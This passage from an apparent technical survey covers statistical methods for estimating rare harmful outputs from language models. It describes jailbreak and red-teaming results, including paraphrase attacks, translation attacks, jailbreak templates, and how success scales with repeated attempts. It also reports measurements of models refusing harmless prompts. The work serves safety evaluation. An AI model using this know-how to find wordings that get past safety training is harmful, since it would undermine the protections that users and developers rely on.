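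In tests, importance sampling matched the estimates from 10,000 plain samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer. About 500 samples were enough for harm probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. It also worked for estimating rates of flattery and invented facts on harmless questions, and there it saved the most samples when the behaviour was rare. The method requires access to the model's weights, and the experiments covered only single answers from models that don't write out their reasoning first.

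### How far can the estimates be trusted?

The comparison with plain sampling leaves out requests for which none of the 10,000 plain answers was harmful, so it can't check the smallest estimates, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 on one request. Confirming that number by plain sampling would take trillions of answers.

Importance sampling can also fail without warning when estimates are small. In the example above, suppose the proposal gives answer A half the time but B only once in 10,000 samples. In 95% of runs with 500 samples, B never appears. The estimate is then 0.00002, a fifth of the true value, and it looks reliable because every harmful answer in the run has the same weight. In the other runs, B usually appears once with a weight of 0.8 and raises the estimate to about 0.0016, which is 16 times too high. The estimates average to the true value over many runs, even though almost no single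 run gives it. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage and point out that the weights in a sample can't show which harmful answers are missing from it.

Yang and colleagues train the proposal's weights instead of adjusting its activations, and penalize it for concentrating on a few kinds of answer. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as 1 in a billion, whose probabilities they could establish independently. For events that depend on certain tokens appearing in the output, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling when the probability was below 1 in 10 million. But with 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error for such events averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, so a true margin of 8 on the −log₁₀ scale could easily be estimated as 7 or 9. The models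 were also small, with at most 2.6 billion parameters, and a training signal for "harmful" is harder to write down than one for the presence of a token.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, independently tested Angell and colleagues' method on Llama-3.1-8B, with mixed results. They used 1,024 samples and compared the average estimate from five runs with an estimate from 10,000 plain samples. The error was 31% for requests about disinformation, 44% for harassment and 129% for illegal goods. The largest error, an estimate of 0.57% instead of 0.25%, is only about 0.4 on the −log₁₀ scale, which may be accurate enough for a safety margin.

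This may not have been a fair test. The proposal is supposed to make harm much more common, but in the rerun only 2.3% of its answers to the disinformation request were harmful, versus 2.6% for the original model. The harm probabilities were also too high for any special method to help much. By a simple calculation, five runs of 1,024 plain samples would typically have been off by about 9%, 7% and 28%.

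Liu and colleagues propose an alternative that samples only from the original model. It generates many answers at once, pausing at intervals to drop some of them and copy those that seem to be heading towards compliance. Suppose there are 100 partial answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and two seem to be heading towards compliance. The algorithm replaces the other 98 with 50 drawn from among them, each with a weight of 0.0196, and replaces the two with 50 copies, each with a weight of 0.0004, so the total weight of each group stays the same. If ten of the copies end in harmful answers and none of the other answers do, the estimated probability of a harmful answer is 10 × 0.0004 = 0.004.

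This estimate is right on average however the algorithm groups the partial answers. The best version groups them by activations early on, when the text is too short to judge, and by the judge's scores later. On the three Llama requests, the errors were 14%, 16% and 26%. The best version was also tested on a rarer event, in which a very small model writes a toxic story, with a probability of about 1 in 80,000. It was about twice as efficient as plain sampling, but its results still varied from run to run by more than the probability itself.

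The method has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes. In another story experiment, Liu and colleagues lowered the judge's threshold after sampling, so that about six times as much output counted as toxic. Importance sampling with the old samples underestimated the new probability by 58%, because it had concentrated its sampling on stories that met the original definition. The versions of the new method that used activations were off by 1% to 2%. Since judges and harm policies change often, an evaluator may want to keep samples that can be scored again.

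### What innocent rewording does to the estimate

Angell and colleagues also measured how much p depends on wording. They had another model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each request, without asking it to make them more effective. Grok-3 refused to paraphrase four requests about biological hazards, which left 309. For many requests, the paraphrases changed the harm probability by several orders of magnitude. The table shows the estimates for one request, about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes.

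| Model | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00000013 | 0.28 |
| Phi-4 | 0.00000093 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0002 | 0.45 |

For Llama, one paraphrase lowers the margin from 6.9 to 0.6 on the −log₁₀ scale. The paraphrase is a request for the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances, which means practically the same thing as the original prompt.

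Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to exaggerate the effect, but Angell and colleagues checked the result with 100 plain samples per prompt on a subset of 100 requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the requests with the original wording and to 61% with the worst paraphrase of each. The figures rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

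Some of the paraphrases are milder than the originals, which may explain part of the increase. One original request asks for help to "trick" a shop into giving a refund, but its paraphrase drops that word and asks how to proceed legally. A model that answers the paraphrase more readily isn't necessarily inconsistent.

A very low probability of harm for one wording of a request is weak evidence that the model will answer other wordings safely. The score margin of an image classifier has the same limitation. Angell and colleagues conclude that a single estimate is of little use for predicting behaviour after release, and they use estimates for many prompts to forecast the risk from new ones.

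### Lower bounds that are certain

Sampling gives either an estimate of p or an interval that misses p a small share of the time. Nazeri and colleagues compute a lower bound on p that is always correct for the given judge. They treat the possible answers as a tree, where the root is the empty answer and each branch adds one token. A complete tree would give p exactly but would be far too large to build.

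Exploring part of the tree is enough to give a lower bound on p. Suppose an evaluator has explored a few branches and found two harmful answers with probabilities of 0.003 and 0.001. Then p is at least 0.004. Any harmful answers in the unexplored branches can only add to this total.

The search can stop as soon as a partial answer is harmful and count every continuation of it as harmful. This assumes that a harmful answer can't become harmless later, which is true by definition for a judge that checks for forbidden words. It could fail for a judge that reads the whole answer and can rate it harmless despite a harmful opening.

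Nazeri and colleagues guide their search with a difference-of-means direction calculated from 64 harmful answers and 64 harmless ones. They explore partial answers that are both likely and closely aligned with this direction. If the direction is wrong, the search finds less harm, but the total probability of the harmful answers it finds is still a valid lower bound on p. This is a safer use of activations than reading a margin directly from them, where an error in the direction would make the margin itself wrong.

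In seven experiments on three open models, the search was limited to generating 1,000 tokens. Plain sampling with the same budget produced about a dozen answers when each was about 80 tokens long, and usually none were harmful. For one request to Phi-4, the Clopper-Pearson interval from sampling ran from 0 to 0.26, while the tree search gave a proven lower bound on p of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The highest lower bound in any experiment was about 1.3 in a million, for a question to Llama 3.2 3B about robbing a bank.

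A bound of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ has little practical importance. It allows for one harmful answer in 50 trillion. A model that samples from its full vocabulary gives every possible answer some probability, so the probability of a harmful answer is never exactly zero. The experiments, however, sampled from only the 10 or 20 most likely tokens at each step, which makes zero possible. The judges were also crude. In one experiment, an answer counted as harmful if it named any of three common software packages, even if the name came after a warning about the law.

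When harm was common, the tree search gave a much looser lower bound than plain sampling. For a request to Llama 3.1 8B about hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi, 10% of the plain samples were harmful at temperature 1.0, and the Clopper-Pearson lower limit was 2.7%. The tree search's lower bound was 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. Both bounds are valid, but anyone who mistook the second for an estimate would think the model almost never gave a harmful answer to this request.

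A lower bound on p, the probability of a harmful answer, sets an upper limit on the margin, just as a successful attack on an image classifier limits that classifier's margin. If p is at least 0.01, the margin on the −log₁₀ scale is at most 2. A high lower bound shows that a prompt is dangerous, but a low one cannot certify safety because the search may have missed harmful answers.

### Bounding harm from above

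Certifying safety requires an upper bound on p, which the evaluator can get from the same tree by also adding up the probabilities of the harmless answers. If the search has confirmed harmless answers with a total probability of 0.90 and harmful ones with 0.02, the remaining 0.08 is unresolved, so p lies between 0.02 and 0.10.

In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) calculate both bounds by always exploring the most probable unfinished answer first. They call a prompt risky if its harm probability is above 10% and safe otherwise. They tested 300 prompts, all with instructions designed to provoke toxic text, and capped answers at 32 tokens. For Qwen3-4B, they certified 54 prompts as risky and 142 as safe, and left the other 104 undecided. They also ran their own version of Nazeri and colleagues' method on 50 of these prompts with Gemma-3-12B. That method certified 20 as risky, compared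 with 47 for *BEAVER*, and by design it couldn't certify any as safe.

A limit of 10% is very loose for dangerous requests, and lowering it takes much more computation. When Wadhwa and colleagues explored answers with probabilities down to 1 in 100, an average of 27% of the probability remained unresolved. Going down to 1 in 10,000 took about 50 times as much computation and still left 18% unresolved. This is partly because a model can phrase a refusal in so many ways. In a separate test, a reasoning model had decided to refuse in 301 cases, but *BEAVER* could certify only one of the resulting answers as safe.

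To show that p is below 1 in 10,000, a tree search would have to confirm that answers making up more than 99.99% of the probability are harmless. Importance sampling can't show this either, because the proposal distribution may have missed some kind of harm. An evaluator who needs an upper bound this low with a stated confidence still needs about 30,000 plain samples with no harmful answers among them.

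### The "safety distance" of diffusion language models

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context*, use a related measure for diffusion language models. These models don't write from left to right. They start with an answer in which every token is hidden and fill it in over a series of steps. At each step, He and colleagues define the distance to the safe region as

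distance = 1 − probability that the answer is safe.

If "safe" means "not harmful", the margin is p, the probability of a harmful answer to the prompt. To estimate it, He and colleagues sample several answers at each step of generation and count those that contain no phrase from a list of safety-related expressions. In LLaDA-1.5, the average count for 100 harmful prompts altered by an automated attack fell over the steps, and answers that partly complied at early steps often became refusals. Under another attack, which succeeded more often, the average count stayed high throughout.

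The probability of a harmful answer to one prompt is a distance in a mathematical sense. It equals the smallest amount of probability that would have to move from unsafe answers to safe ones to make the model completely safe on that prompt. This makes it a reasonable way to track how one model's answers change from step to step.

This probability is a poor safety margin because it measures the distance from perfect safety, which is close to zero for any model that nearly always refuses. Harm probabilities of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million give distances of 0.001 and 0.000001, which would look identical on a graph from 0 to 1. With 100 samples, the estimate for both would usually be exactly zero. The measure also doesn't distinguish a model that would keep refusing under any rewording from one that would comply after one changed word. And because the estimate depends on a list of refusal phrases,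 it has the usual faults of a word-list judge, and "estimated share of answers without a refusal phrase" would be a more accurate name.

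## How much margin is left across many prompts and repeated attempts?

Harm probability describes one answer to one prompt, but a released model gives millions of answers. An engineer would treat the number of answers as the load. If each answer to a prompt is harmful with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harmful answer in N tries is

chance of failure = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

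The term in brackets is the chance that one answer is harmless, and its Nth power is the chance that all N answers are harmless. If p is 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 9.5% after 1,000 tries, 63% after 10,000 and 99.3% after 50,000.

The formula also gives a prompt's capacity, the number of tries at which the chance of failure reaches a chosen limit. With a limit of 50%, this prompt's capacity is about 6,900 tries, so its factor of safety is 6.9 against an attacker who makes 1,000. For a developer who tolerates only a 1% chance of failure, the capacity is 100 tries, a tenth of what the same attacker makes. Each extra unit of margin on the −log₁₀ scale allows ten times as many tries at the same risk.

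The formula assumes that attempts are independent and have the same p. This excludes attackers who adjust each attempt based on what they learned from the last, as Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. Such attackers may need far fewer attempts.

### Averages hide the weak prompts

Suppose two models have the same average harm probability, 0.001, on a large set of dangerous requests. In the first, every request has a harm probability of 0.001. In the second, 1% of the requests have a harm probability of 0.1 and the rest have zero. The table shows the share of requests that produce at least one harmful answer.

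| Tries per request | First model: risk spread evenly | Second model: risk concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.65% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 1.0% |

With 100 requests and 1,000 tries at each, both models give about 100 harmful answers. The first model's harmful answers come from about 63 different requests, while the second's all come from one, which its developer could find and fix. If an evaluator reports only the average, readers can't see this difference.

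A test that tries each request only once can also rank two attacks in the wrong order for an attacker who tries many times. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. The attack that succeeded less often on the first try was more likely than the other to have succeeded by the fifteenth.

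*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) finds that the few mistakes models still make on nearly solved benchmarks come mostly from certain kinds of input. Its method focuses importance sampling on those inputs, which lets it estimate error rates between 0.01% and 0.1% with a relative standard error of about 1%.

### Why repeated attempts follow a power law, or nearly do

On any single prompt, the chance that a model avoids unsafe output on every try falls exponentially with the number of tries. If each try has a 10% chance of producing unsafe output, the chance of avoiding it is 39% after nine tries and 0.003% after 99. But across a set of prompts, the share that have not yet produced unsafe output often falls much more slowly, roughly as a power law, in which each tenfold increase in tries divides the share by the same factor.

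Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how both can be true. Suppose the prompts' harm probabilities, p, are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of prompts still unbroken after N tries is the average of (1 − p)ᴺ, which equals 1/(N + 1). That is 10% after nine tries, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999. By the Nth try, almost all prompts with p well above 1/N have broken, while most with p well below 1/N have not. The unbroken share therefore depends on how many prompts have a harm probability close to zero.

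Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the share of prompts still unbroken after N tries eventually falls as N⁻ᵇ if and only if the density of harm probabilities p near zero is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹. The even spread above has b = 1. With b = 0.5, more prompts have harm probabilities near zero, and ten times as many tries divide the unbroken share by only about 3.2.

In earlier data on repeated attempts at 159 harmful requests, success on each request followed the exponential curve, and for most models the average followed a power law. But Llama 3 8B's average success rate rose faster than any power law. Every request succeeded against it within the allowed number of tries, so it had no prompts with a harm probability near zero to slow the rise.

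If the unbroken share follows a power law, evaluators can predict the result of many tries from a few. Feng and colleagues assume that harm probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They estimate its exponent α from n tries per prompt and extend the curve:

unbroken share after N tries = unbroken share after n tries × (n/N)^α.

For example, if 40% of prompts are unbroken after 100 tries and α is 0.4, about 16% should remain unbroken after 1,000. Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per prompt to predict attack success rates at 1,000 tries, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline.

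Fitting a straight line to the success curve on logarithmic axes is a riskier shortcut. Kazdan and colleagues object that the points on the curve aren't independent, because they come from the same samples, and that the power law may appear only after more tries than the evaluator can run. Suppose the share of prompts still unbroken after N tries is 0.99/N + 0.01/N^0.1. The first term dominates at first, so a line through the results at one and ten tries predicts that 0.013% of prompts will be unbroken after 10,000. The true figure is 0.41%, about 30 times higher. Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a beta distribution to the counts of successes and take most of their samples from the prompts that have broken least often, because these determine the curve at large numbers of tries.

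*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) challenges the power law with a "trap model" borrowed from the physics of glass. The trap model treats a refusal as a state that the AI model escapes by chance, by crossing a barrier whose height varies between prompts. The logarithm of the harm probability p then roughly follows a normal distribution across prompts. As a result, fewer prompts have an extremely small p than a power law requires, and the exponent keeps growing with the number of tries.

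Biroli tested this on open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using up to 400 harmful requests and up to 10,000 random variations of each. For one Qwen model, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 at a few hundred, so doubling the tries cut the share of requests with no successful attempt by about 7% at first and about 75% later. Fitting a fixed exponent to the early tries would therefore overestimate how many requests keep failing after many tries.

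When fitted to 100 variations per prompt, the trap model also predicted the share of prompts still unbroken after up to 10,000 variations to within a factor of about 1.2 on two Qwen models. The beta method of Feng and colleagues was off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9. Under some sets of labels, a plain power law was off by a factor of 20.

Researchers also disagree about what happens after very many tries. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the power law can give way to exponential growth in attack success. In Biroli's data, this switch came from the size of the test set, not from a change in the model. Once all but the hardest of 400 prompts have almost certainly broken, the curve describes that one prompt, and the chance that a single prompt still holds always falls exponentially with the number of tries. When Biroli repeated the analysis with smaller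 sets of prompts, the switch came earlier.

The trap model is better evidence about the shape of the curve than about how safe any AI model is. Biroli set the strength of the variations so that a few percent of attempts would succeed, and most of the variations altered the prompt's numerical form inside the model, which an ordinary user can't do. In a blind audit of 500 answers, people also agreed with only 14% of the main judge's harmful labels, compared with 79% of a stricter judge's. The predictions were about as accurate under the stricter judge, but up to 43 of the 400 prompts then never produced an answer it labeled harmful, and we don't know how small their harm probabilities are.

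### Forecasting the most dangerous prompt

These curves describe a fixed list of prompts, each tried many times, but most prompts after release are new. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a few hundred test prompts to forecast how dangerous the worst prompt among tens of thousands will be. The paper calls a prompt's chance of producing a given behaviour its elicitation probability. When the behaviour is a harmful answer, this is the harm probability.

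The forecast relies on extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, tends towards one of three distributions, much as the average tends towards a normal distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that the relevant one of the three is the Gumbel distribution, in which the chance of exceeding a high value falls exponentially as the value rises.

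Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test prompt.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which is higher for more dangerous prompts.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to rarer prompts, such as the worst in 100,000.

On the −log₁₀ scale, the straight line means that the worst prompt's margin shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a margin of 6 and the worst in 1,000 has a margin of 4. The factor is then two thirds, so the forecast is 2.7 for the worst in 10,000 and 1.8 for the worst in 100,000. At a margin of 1.8, a prompt would produce a harmful answer about once in 60 tries. An evaluator who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 test prompts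 would probably have seen no harmful answers.

Using a Gumbel distribution for these scores is partly a guess. Jones and colleagues note that a model's prediction error follows a similar curve as it falls with longer training, and they suggest that searching through more prompts resembles more training. This is only an analogy, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

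For the main test, the researchers generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of the prompts to forecast results on larger sets, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and their versions without safety training. The table shows the average errors, in orders of magnitude, for these forecasts and for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

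| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a danger threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure, one answer per prompt | 1.3 | 2.5 |

With an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, an event forecast at 1 in 10,000 could easily have an actual probability of 1 in 200. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the worst-prompt forecasts were within one order of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude.

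The direction of the errors also matters, because for safety it is better to overestimate danger than to underestimate it, just as engineers prefer cautious values for loads. The extreme-value method underestimated the danger of the worst prompt 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal distribution.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, because a computer can calculate that without sampling. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole answers and looked for a key term anywhere in them. The average error for the worst prompt was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but this was an easier task. With 100 to 500 answers per prompt, the smallest measurable probability above zero is 0.2%, so the forecasts started from prompts that were already fairly close to failing.

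The method also assumes that future prompts resemble the test prompts. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and that users may find new uses for it. They extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion queries requires six. Angell and colleagues applied the same theory to their harm estimates, but they split their prompts at random, so paraphrases of one request could fall on both sides of the split.

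*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes models so that extreme-value forecasts of their highest risk scores become more accurate. This could help a developer decide how far to trust a forecast, though a model whose worst failures are predictable doesn't necessarily fail less.

For more common failures, a developer can avoid extrapolation by running the new model on conversations like those expected in use and counting the failures. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares such predictions with the rates later seen in production and finds a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A simple guess based on the previous model could match part of this success, because many rates barely change from one model to the next. The simulation beat that guess in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by more than a factor of 1.5, but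 in only three of the nine where it changed less. Direct counting can't measure very rare failures.

### Subset simulation

Structural engineers had the same difficulty with rare collapses, and Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced subset simulation in 2001 to overcome it. The second beam, whose spare capacity averages 100 tons with a standard deviation of 25, shows how the method works.

A computer first draws 1,000 random pairs of capacity and load. In the worst 10% of these, spare capacity is below about 68 tons. The computer keeps those 100 pairs and makes 900 more by changing them slightly at random, rejecting any change that takes spare capacity back above 68 tons. An extra acceptance rule keeps the new pairs in the proportions in which they would naturally occur. The worst tenth of this second group is below 42 tons. Two more rounds lower the threshold to 23 tons and then to 7, and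 about 32% of the pairs below 7 tons have also passed zero, which means failure. The estimate is the product of these shares:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.32 = 0.000032,

or about 3 in 100,000, which matches the exact calculation. The procedure used 4,600 pairs. At best, its typical error would be about 20%, and plain sampling would need more than 800,000 pairs to do as well. In practice the error is larger, because each new pair resembles the one it came from. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) warns that too few samples at each level can make the result substantially wrong.

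*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to language models with a system called RareTrap. The system covers two behaviours that waste computing power: answers of at least 20,000 tokens and answers that repeat themselves almost endlessly. It doesn't measure dangerous content.

Subset simulation needs to make small changes to its inputs, which is hard with text. RareTrap therefore starts from 200 random numbers. It converts them to 40 points in the space where a small "surrogate" model represents its vocabulary, then picks the token nearest to each point. A slight change in the numbers changes few or none of the tokens. The resulting prompts are artificial strings, not questions that people would ask.

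For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, the longest tenth of answers to the first prompts exceeded 878 tokens. The next thresholds were 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and 33.5% of the last group reached 20,000. The estimated probability of reaching 20,000 tokens is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. The estimate used 3,700 prompts. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3%, using 1,900 prompts.

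The choice of surrogate has a large effect. The table shows the estimated probability of an overlong answer for six open models, with prompts built from either the model's own vocabulary space or a small Qwen model's.

| Model | Prompts from its own space | Prompts from Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.5% | 38.5% |
| Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | 54.5% | 0.93% |
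| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.39% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

Nemotron's probability of the behaviour drops by a factor of almost 60 when the prompts come from Qwen's space instead of its own, so it goes from looking far worse than OLMo to looking slightly better. Eshra and colleagues state that the probabilities are reference measures for comparing models under the same prompts, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use. Claude's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts, which is another sign of how unusual they are.

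The researchers checked RareTrap against direct sampling in four settings. In each setting, the average estimate from five RareTrap runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. This supports the method for moderately rare events, but the researchers did not validate it for much smaller probabilities. In 16 of the 40 tests on open models, at least one prompt in ten triggered the behaviour, so RareTrap stopped after 200 prompts without using subset simulation.

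The method needs a measure of partial progress, which is harder to find for harmful answers than for long ones. An 8,000-token answer is closer to 20,000 tokens than an 800-token answer is, but two refusals may look equally firm even when one is much closer to compliance. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) use a judge model's activations to score each answer by how close it lies to known harmful ones. They estimate that measuring a probability of 1 in 100,000 takes about 100,000 samples with subset simulation, a hundredth of the number plain sampling would need.

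They aim to estimate the failure rate across a whole population of users, a small share of whom are attackers. On Llama 3.1 8B, their estimates differed from reference values by an average of 2.6%, but the reference values were themselves uncertain by about 28%. Failures in this test were also rare partly because the researchers multiplied the attacks' success rate, which was 5% to 25%, by an assumed share of attackers, such as 1 in 1,000.

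The correction from "close to known harmful answers" to "harmful" is a deeper problem. Wang and colleagues multiply their estimate by precision divided by recall, both measured on labelled answers. By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals the true failure rate divided by the rate of close answers. Anyone who can measure it on a representative sample could instead count the failures in that sample directly. For a second kind of attack, the same correction gave an error of about 42% until the researchers recalculated it with new labels. The experiment therefore shows that the method's steps are consistent with each other, but is weak evidence that the method can find an unknown rate of harmful answers.

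### How smooth is the boundary between similar prompts?

All these estimates would be easier to trust if models treated similar prompts similarly. The result for one test prompt would then be evidence about similar prompts, and a search that moves in small steps would get steadily closer to a prompt that makes the model fail. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) tested this in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, using harmless prompts that look risky.

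The researchers took 2,000 such prompts from three public collections and generated five paraphrases of each. Automatic filters removed paraphrases that strayed too far from the original meaning, barely changed the wording or fell outside a set range of apparent risk. About 10,000 prompts remained. They sent these to nine models at temperature zero and used a list of refusal phrases to sort the answers.

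The confusion index compares each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the model accepted. It is calculated from differences in the meaning of the tokens, in the probabilities the model gave them and in how predictable the model found each prompt overall. A refusal with an index of at least 0.75 counts as severely confused.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Refusals counted as severely confused |
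|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 50.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 40.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.8% | 6.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.7% | 0.4% |

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refuse equally often, yet their confusion rates differ by a factor of 100. Anonto and colleagues conclude that a refusal rate doesn't show how consistent the refusals are.

The factor of 100 overstates the difference. The average confusion index was 0.737 for Mistral and 0.670 for Qwen, with a standard deviation of less than 0.04 within each model. The cut-off of 0.75 lies just above Mistral's average and more than two standard deviations above Qwen's, so a modest difference in averages becomes a very large difference in how many scores exceed the cut-off. The index is also an indirect measure of inconsistency. Every refused prompt gets five accepted neighbours, even if none of them is a true paraphrase,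 and a high score means the model processes the prompts differently. A simpler statistic would be the share of refused prompts for which the model accepted a paraphrase from the same original.

The researchers also report that 59% of Mistral's refusals of safe-looking prompts worded much like their originals were confused, compared with 28% of its refusals of risky-looking prompts worded differently. The percentages correspond to about 19 of 32 refusals and 5 of 18, too few to settle whether the boundary is most irregular where refusing makes least sense, as the difference would suggest.

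Testing with harmless prompts can reveal only needless refusals. For harmful requests, the main evidence that the boundary is irregular is still Angell and colleagues' finding that innocent paraphrases can change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. An attacker who tries 1,000 wordings once each therefore draws 1,000 different values of p, and a few of the largest may account for most of the risk.

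## Do these measurements predict which prompts and models will fail under attack?

Engineers test a calculated margin by loading a copy of the structure to check that it holds. The equivalent test for language models is to measure the margins of many prompts or models, attack them all, and see whether those with the smallest margins fail first.

A measure that predicts which models will fail may not predict which prompts will. When Chouldechova and colleagues raised a model's temperature, the chance of a harmful answer, averaged over 100 requests, stayed almost flat except at the highest settings, but it varied much more from one request to another. A measure could therefore predict the average correctly without identifying the dangerous requests.

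### What a fair test needs

A convincing test of a margin has four requirements:

- the evaluator measures the margin before the attack, on the plain request;
- a judge that played no part in calculating the margin decides whether the attack succeeded;
- the test includes kinds of attack that nobody used to build or tune the measure;
- the measure does better than running a few attacks and counting the successes.

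The timing of the measurement matters because a jailbreak changes the prompt, so a margin measured on the changed prompt already includes the attack's effect. That margin may be a useful warning, but predicting failure requires a measurement taken before the attack.

The margin and the outcome need separate judges because a shared judge's mistakes would look like successful predictions. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three open models, using 50 harmful requests. One attack translates the requests into less common languages. Its success rate was 96.0% when the judge counted every answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7% when a language model graded the answers against detailed instructions. One model simply translated the request back into English in 31 of its 50 answers. An evaluator who used the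 phrase list to judge both the margin and the outcome would find tiny margins and near-certain failure, and the two results would agree closely even though hardly any of the answers were harmful.

A measure tuned on known attacks may depend on features specific to those attacks. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. They trained probes on five open models to predict, from the activations at the end of each prompt, whether the attack would succeed. On new prompts from the same attacks, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three models and at least 70% for the other two (guessing would score 50%). The researchers then left each of the ten most successful attacks out of training in turn. On the attack left out, average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than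 guessing. Only the probes for a Mistral model, which had little safety training, did consistently better.

Finally, an evaluator could skip the measure and attack the model directly. If attacks succeed 40% of the time, ten attacks estimate that rate with a typical error of about 15 percentage points. This estimate is crude, but it requires no theory of how the model works, so a measure is worth having only if it is more accurate for the same effort.

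The attack budget also has to be fixed, because a measure that correctly predicts which attack works better at one budget can be wrong at another. On one of Nguyen and colleagues' models, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat a story-based attack by 32 points when it could generate up to 25 answers and the story-based attack only one. When both could generate up to five, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. This change also reduced the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

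### Bounded continuation analysis

In the experiment by Kapoor and colleagues, four models refused every plain request under greedy decoding but had very different harm probabilities. The researchers estimated these probabilities with a method they call bounded continuation analysis, which explores a small part of the tree of possible answers. Starting from the prompt, the method keeps the most likely next token, plus the second most likely if the first has a probability below 99%. It repeats this after each token it has kept and stops after eight steps, which gives at most 2⁸ = 256 openings. A judge model labels each opening, and the estimate is the total probability of those labelled harmful.

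Two steps are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a model begins its answer with "I" 90% of the time and "Sure" 7% of the time. After "I", the next token is "cannot" with probability 0.96 or "can" with probability 0.03. After "Sure", the two most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1. If the judge labels every opening harmful except "I cannot", the estimate is

0.90 × 0.03 + 0.07 × (0.8 + 0.1) = 0.09.

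"I cannot" accounts for another 0.864. The remaining 0.046 belongs to branches that the method discarded, and it counts as unknown.

Eight tokens make about six words, which is usually enough to show whether a model is starting to refuse but not enough to contain dangerous instructions. The estimate can be higher or lower than the harm probability of complete answers, because an answer that opens helpfully can turn into a refusal and one that opens cautiously can go on to give harmful advice. The tree may also leave out much of the probability. If two tokens covered 99% of the probability at every step, the tree would retain at least 0.99⁸, or 92%, but two tokens may cover less when more than two are plausible.

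The table compares the estimates for plain requests with the highest estimates under 18 known jailbreak templates. The last column shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer when the researchers sampled full answers under the templates.

| Model | Plain request | Worst of 18 templates | Requests with any harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002 | 0.144 | 76.7% |
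| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.004 | 0.906 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.004 | 0.907 | 100% |
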